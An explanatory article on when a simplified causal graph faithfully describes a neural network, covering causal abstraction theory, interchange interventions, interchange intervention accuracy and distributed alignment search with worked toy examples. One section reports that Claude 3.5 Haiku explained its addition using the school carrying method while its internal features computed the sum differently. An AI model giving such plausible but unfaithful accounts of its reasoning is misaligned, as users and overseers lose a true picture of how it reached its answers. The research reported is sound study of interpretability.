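# When a simplified causal graph genuinely explains a neural network's behavior

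## What is a causal graph of a neural network, and what would make it faithful?

A causal graph of a neural network is a small diagram of how the network gets from an input to an output. Its nodes represent parts of the network or quantities it computes, and its arrows represent the influence of one node on another. Such graphs are a main product of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to recover the algorithms inside trained networks. A graph may have ten nodes where the network has billions of parameters, so it omits nearly everything, and it can also misrepresent what it includes.

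A neural network takes a list of numbers as input and passes it through a series of layers that do simple arithmetic. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by coefficients called weights, sums the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as one that turns negative values into zero. The results are the layer's activations. An automatic training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a list of activations at each token position, and gives every possible next token a score. Most language models are transformers, in which attention layers move information between token positions and layers called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process it within each position.

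### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the variables it depends on. The model's graph has an arrow from Y to X if changing Y alone can change the value that X's rule returns. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value instead of the one its rule would compute, then recomputes everything downstream and leaves everything upstream unchanged.

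Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Causal Abstraction* that is small enough to work through by hand. The input is two pairs of shapes. The correct output is True if both pairs match or neither does, and False otherwise. An obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, Y1 for whether the first pair matches and Y2 for whether the second does. Its output, Z, is True if Y1 and Y2 agree and False otherwise. Suppose the first pair is two pentagons and the second is a triangle and a square. Y1 is True and Y2 is False, so Z is False. If we force Y1 to False without changing the shapes, Z becomes True even though the pentagons still match, because Z depends on the pentagons only through Y1.

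A lookup table with the right output for each of the 81 possible inputs (three shapes in four places) gives the same answers as the algorithm, but it has no intermediate variable Y1 whose value could be changed. The two can't be distinguished by their inputs and outputs alone, but intervening in the middle of the computation reveals the difference.

### A complete account that explains little

A neural network is already a causal model by this definition. Its variables are its activations, and its weights set the rules for computing them. Researchers can read and set every activation exactly, which nobody can do with the weather or a brain. Geiger and colleagues point out that, in that sense, we know all the low-level causal facts about a network before any interpretability research begins. But a person can't learn why the network answered as it did by reading through the weights.

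Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, attribute the difficulty of understanding a trained network to its size. People can understand the code that defines a network and trains it to recognise objects, which can be fewer than 100 lines long. But the trained network has millions of weights, and nobody can state compactly how it tells a cat from a dog. Lillicrap and Kording compare tic-tac-toe, where three rules are enough for unbeatable play across 255,168 possible games, with Go, which has no known short set of rules for playing well. Any small set leaves out much that matters. They suspect that much of what a capable network has learned is like Go, because the world it learned from is full of details that no rule can summarise.

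If they are right, researchers cannot draw a small graph of everything a large network does. Individual behaviors may still be easier to compress, and the graphs researchers draw cover one behavior or one prompt.

### An algorithm, a circuit, an attribution graph

Some graphs depict an algorithm that a researcher wrote down first and then looked for in the network. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tests four such algorithms on Alpaca, a language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt told the model to say yes only if a price lay between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars. The first algorithm checks the price against the lower bound and keeps the result as an intermediate variable. The second checks both bounds separately and combines the results. The third measures how far the price lies from the midpoint of the interval, and the fourth treats the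 interval as a single value. All four give the correct answer on every input. The researchers took internal values that Alpaca had computed for one prompt, inserted them while it processed another, and compared its answer with the one each algorithm predicted. For the two algorithms with boundary checks, the predictions matched at least 85 percent of the time, which is how often Alpaca solved the task itself. For the other two, the best figure was about 72 percent.

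A circuit is a subset of a network's components, with the connections between them, that carries out one behavior. The best-known example is in *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The paper identifies 26 attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, that are responsible for most of this behavior. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others use that signal to turn attention away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output. The graph leaves out the MLP layers, although the model fails at the task when all the MLP layers after the first are knocked out together. It therefore describes how attention moves the names around, but not the other computation the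 task needs.

An attribution graph covers a single prompt. Its nodes are mostly features, which are directions or units in the activations that researchers take to stand for one concept, and its arrows are influences between nodes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) computed one for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on a prompt that asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the simplified graph, features for "Dallas" activate features for "Texas", and these combine with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The graph also includes a more direct path from "Dallas" to "Austin". Such graphs describe influences in a replacement model, a more readable stand-in for the network, so Lindsey and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis about the original. They got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

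These graphs are incomplete in different ways. Wu and colleagues' algorithm is made up of quantities, such as "the price is above the lower bound", and someone must still find where the network represents each one. Wang and colleagues' circuit shows which heads are involved, but working out what each head does is a separate task. Features in an attribution graph have both a location and a label, but people supply the labels and group the features by hand, and another prompt may need a different graph.

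### Faithful and plausible

All of these graphs are easy to follow, which is a reason for caution. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two properties that researchers had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes how the model reaches its output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a person. An explanation can have either property without the other. In their worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached it.

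Asking people whether an explanation is good measures only its plausibility. Anyone who could tell whether an explanation matches the model's reasoning would already understand the model and would not need the explanation, so people can only compare it with how they would have reasoned themselves. Jacovi and Goldberg also reject scoring explanations against human-written answers, because a faithful explanation of a mistake should look wrong.

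An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that supposedly highlights the words behind each prediction. It actually highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when the model is wrong. Users quickly learn to distrust predictions with highlighted punctuation and make better decisions, even though every highlight is wrong about what the model relied on.

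People can still design an experiment on the network and read its result, but their approval cannot replace the experiment. Faithfulness can be a matter of degree. Every simplification loses information, so some input will always expose a mismatch, and Jacovi and Goldberg ask for faithfulness to be graded by task and by region of the input space. How to measure those degrees is still unsettled. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, describes a range of proxies whose results can differ across tasks and models.

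A causal graph can match a network's outputs without being faithful to how the network computes them. Jacovi and Goldberg found that many evaluations relied on the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The price-tagging task is a counterexample, because four algorithms give the same answer on every input but compute it differently. A test that compared only answers would pass all four.

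### How a language model adds, and how it says it adds

A language model's explanation of its own answer can be plausible without being faithful. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that people find such explanations persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sum 36 + 59 and computed an attribution graph, which partly shows the internal steps behind its answer, 95. The graph has two parallel paths. In one, features for the rough size of the two numbers feed a feature for "the sum is near 92". In the other, features for the last digits feed a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, which feeds a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, a sum near 92 and a last digit of 5 give 95.

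The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones to get 15, carry the 1, and add the tens. They also computed a graph for the answer in that conversation and found that the model had used the same features as before. Their explanation is that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, and separately learned to do arithmetic by whatever means training happened to produce.

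The attribution graph describes a stand-in, so this may only set one unverified explanation against another. But there is some evidence from the original network. The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active when the model predicts the year in certain academic citations, where the year follows from the volume number and the journal's founding date. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it there with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998, as expected, since 6 + 9 ends in 5 and 9 + 9 ends in 8.

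According to *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, another model, Llama 3.1 8B, also adds numbers differently from the way people learn in school. The paper reports that the model represents a number as positions on several circles, one for its remainder after division by 2 and others for 5, 10 and 100, and adds on each circle separately. Goodfire tested this by shifting the positions and watching the answer change, but it had to push them many times beyond their natural size, and it calls its account incomplete.

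Language models can sometimes report their internal states accurately. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, inserted the activation pattern for a concept into Claude models and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 percent of the time. Lindsey counts a report as grounded only if a different internal state would have led to a different report. To be faithful, a causal graph must meet a similar condition about interventions.

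### What a graph commits its author to

A causal graph predicts the results of experiments, including many that nobody has run. An arrow implies that forcing its source to a new value changes its target in the way the rule describes, and a missing arrow implies that it does not. For example, the Dallas graph implies that suppressing the "Dallas" features weakens "Texas", and that suppressing the "capital" features does not affect "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues tested both predictions in the original network and found that the first held and the second held approximately. When they then replaced the "Texas" features with features for "California", the model answered "Sacramento".

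So the question to ask of a graph is which claims it makes about interventions, and whether those claims are true. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives the question a form that a statistician can work with: the expected value of a score, over a stated distribution of inputs and a stated distribution of interventions. In symbols,

F = E[ s( N(x, i), G(x, i) ) ],

where x is an input, i is an intervention, N(x, i) is what the network does under that intervention, G(x, i) is what the graph predicts, and s is a bounded score, for instance 1 if the two agree and 0 if they do not. A figure of 0.9 means little until its author has said which inputs and which interventions went into the average. A graph can score well when researchers swap in activations from similar sentences and badly when they set the same activations to zero.

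The kind of evidence also limits the kind of claim it can support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. A correlation between some activations and refusal shows only that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they influence refusal under the tested conditions. This does not show that they are *the* refusal mechanism, or that they will matter in the same way under new jailbreaks.

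Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that researchers routinely skip this last step. None of the ten papers they examined had a section stating the assumptions under which a test result would single out the proposed mechanism, although six discussed some of them in passing. The sample is small and hand-picked, and a second audit of 30 papers adds little on this point because its coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details. However common the omission is, a successful test singles out a mechanism only under such assumptions. If replacing "Texas" with "California" changes the answer to "Sacramento", the result matches the graph's prediction. Concluding that the model ordinarily finds "Austin" by the same route also requires assuming that the inserted features did not activate some other pathway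 that is normally idle, and the swap alone cannot establish that.

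## When is a small causal model a true simplification of a network?

A small causal model is a true simplification of a network if it leaves out detail but still correctly predicts the effects of interventions. The mathematical theory of causal abstraction makes this condition exact. Researchers in causal inference developed the theory for systems that people describe at several levels of detail, such as gases, brains and elections, and others later applied it to neural networks. For a neural network, the detailed model is the network and the simple model is a graph a researcher has drawn.

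### A simplification that failed

In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) motivate the theory with an example from medicine. Doctors once treated total cholesterol as a single cause of heart disease. Some experiments found that raising it made heart disease more likely, and others found the opposite. Total cholesterol is the sum of LDL, which harms the heart, and HDL, which protects it. A diet that adds LDL and a diet that adds HDL can raise the total by the same amount but have opposite effects on the heart.

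A laboratory can measure total cholesterol accurately, but there are many ways to raise it, and they have different effects, so no rule can compute the effect on the heart from the total alone. A graph with an arrow from total cholesterol to heart disease is therefore wrong about how interventions affect the body.

Rubenstein and colleagues prove that a modeller can safely replace a group of causes with their average, and a group of effects with theirs, if the effects depend linearly on the causes and every cause has the same total influence on the effects. Raising any one of the causes by a given amount then changes the average effect by the same amount.

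### The central equation

Call the detailed model L, for low-level, and the simple one H, for high-level. To compare them, a researcher needs two translations. One, written τ (tau), turns a complete state of L into a state of H. The other, written ω (omega), turns an intervention on L into an intervention on H. In the notation of Geiger and colleagues, H is an exact transformation of L if

τ(Solve(L_i)) = Solve(H_ω(i))

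for every intervention i that ω translates. Here L_i is the low-level model with intervention i in force, and Solve gives the values that all its variables take once the computation has run.

Under the equation, two ways of getting from a low-level intervention to a high-level result must agree. One is to intervene on the network, run it, and translate the resulting state into the terms of the graph. The other is to translate the intervention, apply it to the graph, and run the graph. Rubenstein and colleagues wrote their version for models with random inputs, so the two ways must give the same probability distribution. The rules of a trained network are fixed, so Geiger and colleagues leave probability out.

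Rubenstein and colleagues put two conditions on ω. Every intervention on the simple model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, because otherwise no experiment on the system could check some of the graph's claims. And ω must preserve order, which means that if one low-level intervention only adds a step to another, the same must hold for their translations. Suppose that Y is the sum of X1 and X2, and that X1 is normally 1. Setting X2 to 0 makes Y equal to 1, and also setting X1 to 0 makes Y equal to 0. The second intervention only adds a step to the first, but their translations, "set Y to 1" and "set Y to 0", contradict each other. Someone reasoning with Y alone would think that the second experiment required undoing the first.

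If H is an exact transformation of a middle model, and that model is an exact transformation of L, then H is also an exact transformation of L. Researchers can therefore simplify a network in stages.

### Two loopholes

The equation can hold even between two unrelated models. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) show this by taking any two models and allowing no interventions on either. They fix the background conditions, so that each model has only one actual state, and define τ to map every state of one model to the actual state of the other. The equation then holds in both directions, because there are no interventions to test.

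Another of their examples involves two switches, X1 and X2. In one model X1 controls X2, and in the other the switches are independent. The only intervention allowed on the first model is setting X1, and the only one allowed on the second is setting both switches to the same value. If ω pairs these interventions with each other, the models always agree, because both switches end up in the same position. Each model then counts as a transformation of the other, even though only the first has an arrow from X1 to X2.

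The trick depends on choosing ω freely, which Beckers and Halpern prevent by deriving ω from τ. An intervention on the network fixes some variables and leaves a set of states possible, and τ maps these to a set of states of the graph. If some intervention on the graph leaves exactly that set possible, the two interventions correspond. Otherwise, the intervention on the network has no counterpart. In the example with the switches, τ leaves every state as it is, so "set X1" can correspond only to "set X1", which rules out the false match. Beckers and Halpern also require τ to reach every state of the graph, so that the graph cannot include possibilities the network lacks.

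A simple model can be a true simplification even if it cannot represent every intervention on the detailed system. Suppose 99 people vote on a proposition after a campaign that can run two advertisements, and the simple model replaces the individual votes with the totals of three groups of 33. Running an advertisement corresponds to an intervention in the simple model, and so does fixing all 33 votes in a group. Forcing only voter 3 to vote yes does not, because it does not determine the group's total.

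The equation can fail again when one low-level variable contributes to two high-level ones. Beckers and Halpern describe a falling object by its velocity, height and mass, and then more simply by its kinetic and potential energy. Fixing the mass alone leaves every combination of the two energies possible, since velocity and height can still vary. By the rule above, the matching high-level intervention is to do nothing. But changing the mass of an object with a particular velocity and height changes both energies, so the equation fails. It holds again if the modeller forbids interventions on mass alone.

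### Constructive abstraction

For networks, researchers mostly use a version of the theory that rules out such overlaps. Beckers and Halpern call this version constructive abstraction and expected it to be the most useful in practice. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) restated their definitions for work on networks, and Geiger and colleagues build on those definitions.

Each variable X of the simple model has its own group of low-level variables, Π_X. The groups don't overlap, and low-level variables that correspond to nothing in the graph go into a leftover group. For each X, a map π_X translates the values of Π_X into values of X. The groups and their maps make up the alignment map. They determine τ, which translates a state group by group, and ω, which translates interventions that set whole groups. H is a constructive abstraction of L if the central equation holds for this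 τ and ω.

The maps for inputs and outputs are usually obvious. Geiger and colleagues derive the others by running the network and the graph on the same input. The map π_X then takes the group's values in the network to the value of X in the graph. If two inputs give the group identical values but give X different ones, no such map exists, and the alignment fails even without interventions. Maps made this way cover only values that the network reaches on some input, so they suit interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the one from a run on another input.

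Theorists have not settled on one definition. Beckers and Halpern conjectured that, under a few technical conditions, every abstraction in which all high-level interventions have low-level counterparts is constructive. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) gives examples of such abstractions that are not constructive. In *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, Lorenz and Tull (2026) find no consensus on which notion suits which situation. They also propose a stricter form of constructive abstraction, which compares the results of interventions as the ordinary form does, but also requires each rule in the simple model to correspond to an arrangement of components in the detailed one.

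### A network that runs the algorithm

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) describes a network small enough to check completely. The network does the earlier task with two pairs of shapes, but its inputs, x1 to x4, are zeros and ones instead of shapes. The simple model is the same algorithm as before. Its variables B1 and B2 record whether the first and second pairs match, and its answer, C, is yes if B1 and B2 have the same value.

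The network's first hidden layer has four units:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), h3 = ReLU(x3 − x4), h4 = ReLU(x4 − x3).

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. At most one of h1 and h2 can be positive, so their sum, d1, is the size of the difference between x1 and x2. In the same way, d2 = h3 + h4 is the size of the difference in the second pair. The four units of the second hidden layer compute ReLU(d1 − d2), ReLU(d2 − d1), d1 and d2. The output layer multiplies these by 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, adds them up and applies ReLU:

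y = ReLU(|d1 − d2| − 0.99·d1 − 0.99·d2).

An output of zero means yes and a positive output means no.

In the alignment map, B1 corresponds to h1 and h2, and its value is "same" if the two units are equal. B2 corresponds to h3 and h4 in the same way. No variable corresponds to the second hidden layer.

On the base input (1,1,1,0), the first pair matches and the second does not, so d1 is 0, d2 is 1, and the output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, which means no. We then replace h1 and h2 with their values from the source input (1,0,0,0), whose first pair does not match, so h1 becomes 1 and h2 becomes 0. Now d1 and d2 are both 1, the sum before the last ReLU is 0 − 1.98, and the output is 0, which means yes. In the simple model, the same intervention changes B1 from "same" to "different". B2 was already "different", so the two now agree and C becomes yes, as in the network.

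One successful swap proves little, but a full proof is possible for this network. Everything after the first layer depends only on d1 and d2. When every input is 0 or 1, d1 and d2 are each 0 or 1 too, whichever inputs supplied the hidden values, so there are only four cases to check.

| First pair | Second pair | Network output y | Network's answer | Simple model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | yes | yes |
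| same | different | 0.01 | no | no |
| different | same | 0.01 | no | no |
| different | different | 0 | yes | yes |

The simple model is right in all four, so it correctly predicts every interchange intervention on B1, B2 or both. Geiger and colleagues built a larger network for the version with shapes. Its 81 inputs give 6,561 combinations of a base with one source and 531,441 of a base with two, and their code confirms that the simple model matches the network on all of them.

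The proof covers only values that the network can reach. No input makes h1 and h2 both equal to 1, but an experimenter can set both to 1. If the second pair matches, d1 is 2 and d2 is 0, so the output is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which means no. Because h1 and h2 are equal, however, the alignment map classifies the first pair as "same", and the simple model answers yes. Geiger, Harding and Icard restrict constructive abstraction to interventions that are consistent with what happens in the network on its inputs, so their claim does not cover this one. The graph would be false as a claim about every possible setting of the hidden units.

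The choice of groups matters too. Suppose a researcher matched B1 with h1 alone. The pairs (1,1) and (0,1) both make h1 equal to 0, but only the first pair has equal values, so no map from h1 to "same" or "different" could be right for both. This is true even though h1 is clearly involved in the comparison.

### Three ways to simplify

Geiger and colleagues show that any alignment map breaks down into three operations: ignoring variables, merging variables and merging values. In the hand-built network, the researcher ignores the second hidden layer and links the first layer directly to the output. The researcher then merges h1 and h2 into one variable whose possible values are the pairs (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), and does the same with h3 and h4. Finally, the researcher merges (1,0) and (0,1) into the single value "different", relabels (0,0) as "same", and merges all positive outputs into "no".

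A causal model can safely leave out variables if its remaining rules include the computation those variables performed. Rubenstein and colleagues prove that, in a model without loops, dropping variables that nobody intervenes on gives an exact transformation. In the example, the output rule includes the arithmetic of the second hidden layer. Deleting that layer's contribution instead would break the network. When a circuit diagram leaves out a component, readers need to know whether its computation was moved into another rule or deleted.

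Merging variables loses no information about the network's state, because the new variable lists all the old values, but the researcher can no longer intervene on only part of the group. The merged graph may also be harder to read. If A affects B and B affects C, merging A with C produces a loop between the merged variable and B. Geiger and colleagues allow such loops and treat the model as a set of equations to solve.

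Merging values provides most of the gain in readability because it turns numbers into concepts, but it can also make a simplification false. The merged values must have the same effects on everything else in the graph. The pairs (1,0) and (0,1) meet this condition because both make d1 equal to 1 and affect the rest of the network only through d1. Total cholesterol does not, because it merges blood states that have the same sum but different effects on the heart.

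### Right on every input and still false

A graph can merge the wrong values and still give the correct output for every input. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. Two of its hidden units compute ReLU(x1 − x2) and ReLU(x2 − x1), and a third computes x1 + x2. The output is half the sum of all three:

½(ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1) + x1 + x2).

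For the input (2,5), the units that compute differences hold 0 and 3, the sum is 7, and the output is ½(0 + 3 + 7) = 5.

An obvious explanation is that the network determines which number is larger and then copies it. This graph has one intermediate variable, whose value is "first" or "second" depending on which number is larger. The natural place to look for it is in the two difference units, since the first is positive when x1 is larger and the second is positive when x2 is larger. A rival graph uses the absolute difference as its intermediate variable, adds it to the sum of the two numbers, and halves the result. Both graphs return the maximum for every pair of positive numbers.

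Borrowing the two difference units from another input separates them. In each row of this table the base input is (2,5).

| Source input | Borrowed units | Network | "Decide, then copy" | "Half of sum plus difference" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (9,1) | 8, 0 | 7.5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| (1,9) | 0, 8 | 7.5 | 5 | 7.5 |
| (9,6) | 3, 0 | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| (3,6) | 0, 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

With the source (9,1), the copying graph takes the value "first" from the source and copies the first number of the base input, 2. The network outputs 7.5, which does not occur in the base input, so it cannot be copying a number from there. The copying graph agrees with the network only when the source numbers differ by the same amount, and in the same direction, as the base numbers. The other graph always agrees. Because the network uses only the sum of the two units, this graph's prediction holds even if an experimenter forces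 both units to be positive, which no input does.

The copying graph merges (8,0) with (3,0) because the first number is larger in both, but those values lead to different outputs, 7.5 and 5. It also keeps (3,0) and (0,3) apart, although they have the same effect. A correct simplification of this network merges (3,0) with (0,3) and keeps (8,0) separate from them.

The two difference units carry enough information to determine without error which number is larger, but the output layer discards that information by adding the units together. Geiger, Harding and Icard hold that a part of a system represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the system uses that information for the task. For "which is larger", the difference units meet the first condition but not the second.

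Geiger and colleagues made this mistake themselves. Their paper, as published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025, presents the copying graph as a constructive abstraction of the network and derives it by the three operations. The derivation replaces the network's output formula with one that copies x1 or x2. The two formulas agree as long as the hidden units hold values computed from the current input, but they differ once someone swaps those values. (The rule for merging values has a separate error. It checks whether the first unit is at least zero, which is always true after ReLU.) The theory does not depend on the example, and its own equation is enough to show that the derivation is wrong.

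### Approximate abstraction

No small graph is likely to satisfy the central equation exactly for a large trained network. Rubenstein and colleagues already suggested relaxing it, since a slightly inaccurate model with few variables may be preferable to an exact one that is too complex to use. Geiger and colleagues turn the equation into a score:

S over i drawn from P of [ Sim( τ(Solve(L_i)), Solve(H_ω(i)) ) ].

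The two states inside the brackets are the ends of the two routes. Sim measures the similarity or distance between them, P is a probability distribution over interventions, and S is a statistic, such as the average, that reduces the results to one number. Researchers have to choose all three. Asiaee's measure of fidelity has the same structure and uses the average as S.

Geiger and colleagues illustrate the score with a model that adds whole numbers and a coarser one that adds only multiples of ten. Suppose the translation rounds every number down to a multiple of ten. For 14 + 23, the detailed model gives 37, which becomes 30, and the coarse model adds 10 and 20 and also gets 30. For 17 + 28, the detailed model gives 45, which becomes 40, but the coarse model still gives 30. The coarse model is off by ten whenever the last digits add to ten or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible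 pairs of last digits. If all pairs are equally likely, the average error is 4.5.

The same coarse model gets a different score under other error measures or on other inputs. It matches exactly in 55 percent of cases, and its largest error is 10. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) uses this kind of worst-case measure, taking the maximum distance over all interventions because an average can obscure a rare failure. If every last digit is 4 or less, the error is zero by any measure.

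The choice of interventions can hide a false graph. For example, an evaluator might test the "decide, then copy" graph on the maximum network, using positive numbers drawn at random from a continuous range. If every intervention sets only the inputs, the outputs match 100 percent of the time. If every intervention swaps the difference units, the outputs almost never match. If nine in ten interventions set only the inputs and the rest swap the difference units, the score is about 90 percent, which reflects the evaluator's mix of tests rather than how the network works.

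The choice of distance matters in a similar way. The central equation requires every variable of the simple model to match, including the intermediate ones. Interchange intervention accuracy, the score researchers most often report for a proposed algorithm, is a special case of the formula above that compares only the outputs.

*Approximate Causal Abstraction* proves that, for constructive maps, if a simple model is an approximate abstraction of a detailed one, then it is an exact abstraction of some altered version of the detailed model. An algorithm can find this altered version in time polynomial in the number of interventions and background conditions. The error then lies entirely in the difference between the original detailed model and the altered one.

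A graph that matches a network imperfectly can sometimes be the more useful description. Geiger, Harding and Icard imagine a network that correctly judges whether two inputs are the same, except for one pair of different inputs that it treats as the same. Adding that exception to the graph would make the match exact, but it would also make the wrong answer part of the algorithm. With the simpler graph, a researcher can say that the network answered wrongly because it misrepresented the pair. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm may also predict more, though they leave open how to weigh this against accuracy.

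### When a variable is spread across units

The hand-built network keeps each comparison in its own pair of units, but training rarely produces such a clear separation. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that an earlier study could not find groups of units that matched B1 and B2 in a network trained on the task with two pairs. The information lay in overlapping patterns across many units.

A two-unit example from Geiger and colleagues shows how this defeats a search by groups. The inputs x1 and x2 are each 0 or 1, and the output should be 1 only if both are 1. The network stores them in two hidden units after rotating them by 20 degrees:

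y1 = 0.94·x1 + 0.34·x2, y2 = −0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2.

The output layer undoes the rotation and checks whether x1 + x2 equals 2. The rotation loses no information, but neither unit represents x1 on its own. Suppose we try to change x1 to 0 by running the network on the base input (1,1) and replacing y1 with its value from the source input (0,1). Undoing the rotation then gives about 0.12 for x1 and 0.68 for x2. The swap has changed both quantities, and neither has a value that the simple model allows.

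The remedy is to describe the hidden layer in rotated coordinates before forming any groups. Geiger and colleagues call such a change of description a translation. It loses no information because the rotation can be reversed. After the translation, one coordinate holds x1 and the other holds x2, so a researcher can set either without changing the other. In the original network, changing one of these coordinates means adjusting both units together.

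Geiger, Harding and Icard define a network as implementing a simple model if the model is a constructive abstraction of some permitted translation of the network. For the trained network, rotating one hidden layer was enough to reveal B1 and B2, and distributed alignment search finds this rotation by gradient descent. The definition depends heavily on which translations are permitted, because a translation flexible enough to compute the algorithm itself could make almost any graph fit.

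## How do you test whether a network runs a proposed algorithm?

To test whether a network runs an algorithm, researchers make the same internal change, called an intervention, to both and check whether they still give the same answer. The central equation of causal abstraction requires the two to agree under every intervention it covers. A large network allows too many interventions to try them all, so researchers try a sample and report how often the two agree.

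They usually begin with a guess about the algorithm and then search the network for its variables, an approach that *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls "what-then-where". The procedure has five steps:

1. Write the algorithm as a causal model and choose an intermediate variable, such as "the first pair matches".
2. Propose where the network stores it: a layer, a token position if the network is a language model, and a group of units or a subspace of the activations.
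3. Pick a base input and a source input. Run the network on both, copy the activations at the proposed place from the source run into the base run, and let everything downstream recompute.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, which gives a predicted answer.
5. Compare the network's answer with the prediction, and repeat with other pairs of inputs.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The share of swaps after which the answers match is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For one variable and n possible inputs,

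IIA = (1/n²) Σ_b Σ_s 1[ N(b, s) = A(b, s) ].

The base is b and the source is s. N(b, s) is the network's answer on b with the activations from s swapped in, A(b, s) is the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and 1[ ] is 1 if the two answers are equal and 0 otherwise.

If the base and the source are the same input, the swap replaces a value with itself, so N(b, b) and A(b, b) are the answers the network and the algorithm give without a swap. For an algorithm that always solves the task, the average over these n pairs is the network's accuracy. Only the other n² − n pairs test the inside of the network.

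A high IIA can mean less than it seems to. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, describe a variant of the two-unit network with rotated inputs, which also computes "x1 and x2". Its hidden units are

h1 = 0.94·x1 − 0.34·x2, h2 = 0.34·x1 + 0.94·x2,

and it answers True if h1 + h2 is more than 1.8. Suppose we propose that h1 stores x1. With base (0,1) and source (1,1), the algorithm borrows x1 = 1 and answers True. In the network h1 becomes 0.60 and h2 stays at 0.94, which adds up to 1.54, so the answer is False. The proposal is wrong, but this is the only one of the 16 possible swaps that exposes it.

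| Proposed place for x1 | Matching swaps | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| A place with no effect on the output | 12 of 16 | 75% |
| Unit h1 | 15 of 16 | 94% |
| The right direction, after undoing the 20-degree rotation | 16 of 16 | 100% |

A place with no effect scores 75 percent because only four of the swaps change the algorithm's answer. An IIA score is therefore hard to interpret without the score of a randomly chosen place as a baseline.

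### Distributed alignment search

In this example we knew the angle of rotation. Geiger and colleagues developed distributed alignment search (DAS) to learn the rotation when it is unknown. The researcher chooses a layer with d activations and the number of dimensions, k, to give each variable. DAS then learns a d × d matrix R that rotates the activations without stretching them. After the rotation, the first k coordinates represent the first variable, the next k represent the second, and so on.

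For a swap of one variable, the layer's new activations are

h′ = R⁻¹( P₀·R·h(b) + P₁·R·h(s) ).

Here h(b) and h(s) are the activations on the base and source inputs. P₁ keeps the coordinates assigned to the variable and sets the rest to zero, and P₀ does the opposite. The formula rotates both sets of activations, takes the variable's coordinates from the source and the others from the base, and rotates the result back to give h′. The rest of the network then runs on h′.

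R starts out arbitrary, so the first swaps mix up unrelated information. Each training example consists of a base, a source and the answer the algorithm gives after the swap. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives that answer a low probability. Gradient descent adjusts R to reduce the loss. The network's weights and the algorithm stay fixed, so training can change only which part of the activations the swap replaces.

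Because k is fixed during training, researchers have to repeat the search with different values of k. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) does this, keeps the rotation with the best results, and scores it on swaps held out from training. The held-out test matters because a search over many rotations may find one that happens to fit its training examples.

You can find a variable with a rotation only if the network stores it in a linear subspace. Nonlinear maps can reveal variables stored in other ways, but they could also fit almost any algorithm to the network.

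### The first results

Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on the task with two pairs of objects. They trained small three-layer networks until they made no errors on new inputs. They then used DAS to search for two variables, one representing whether the first pair matches and the other whether the second pair matches.

In the first layer, the best IIA with DAS was 1.00, from a network with 16 units per layer. A search through groups of neighbouring units reached only 0.60. Replacing the learned rotation with the closest assignment of whole units gave 0.73, so the search had missed better groupings. In the third layer, DAS did little better than the 0.50 expected from guessing, perhaps because the network had already combined the two comparisons.

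These scores are the best of three runs and come from training data. Overfitting is unlikely to explain them, since the largest rotation matrix had 1,024 entries and DAS trained on 640,000 examples.

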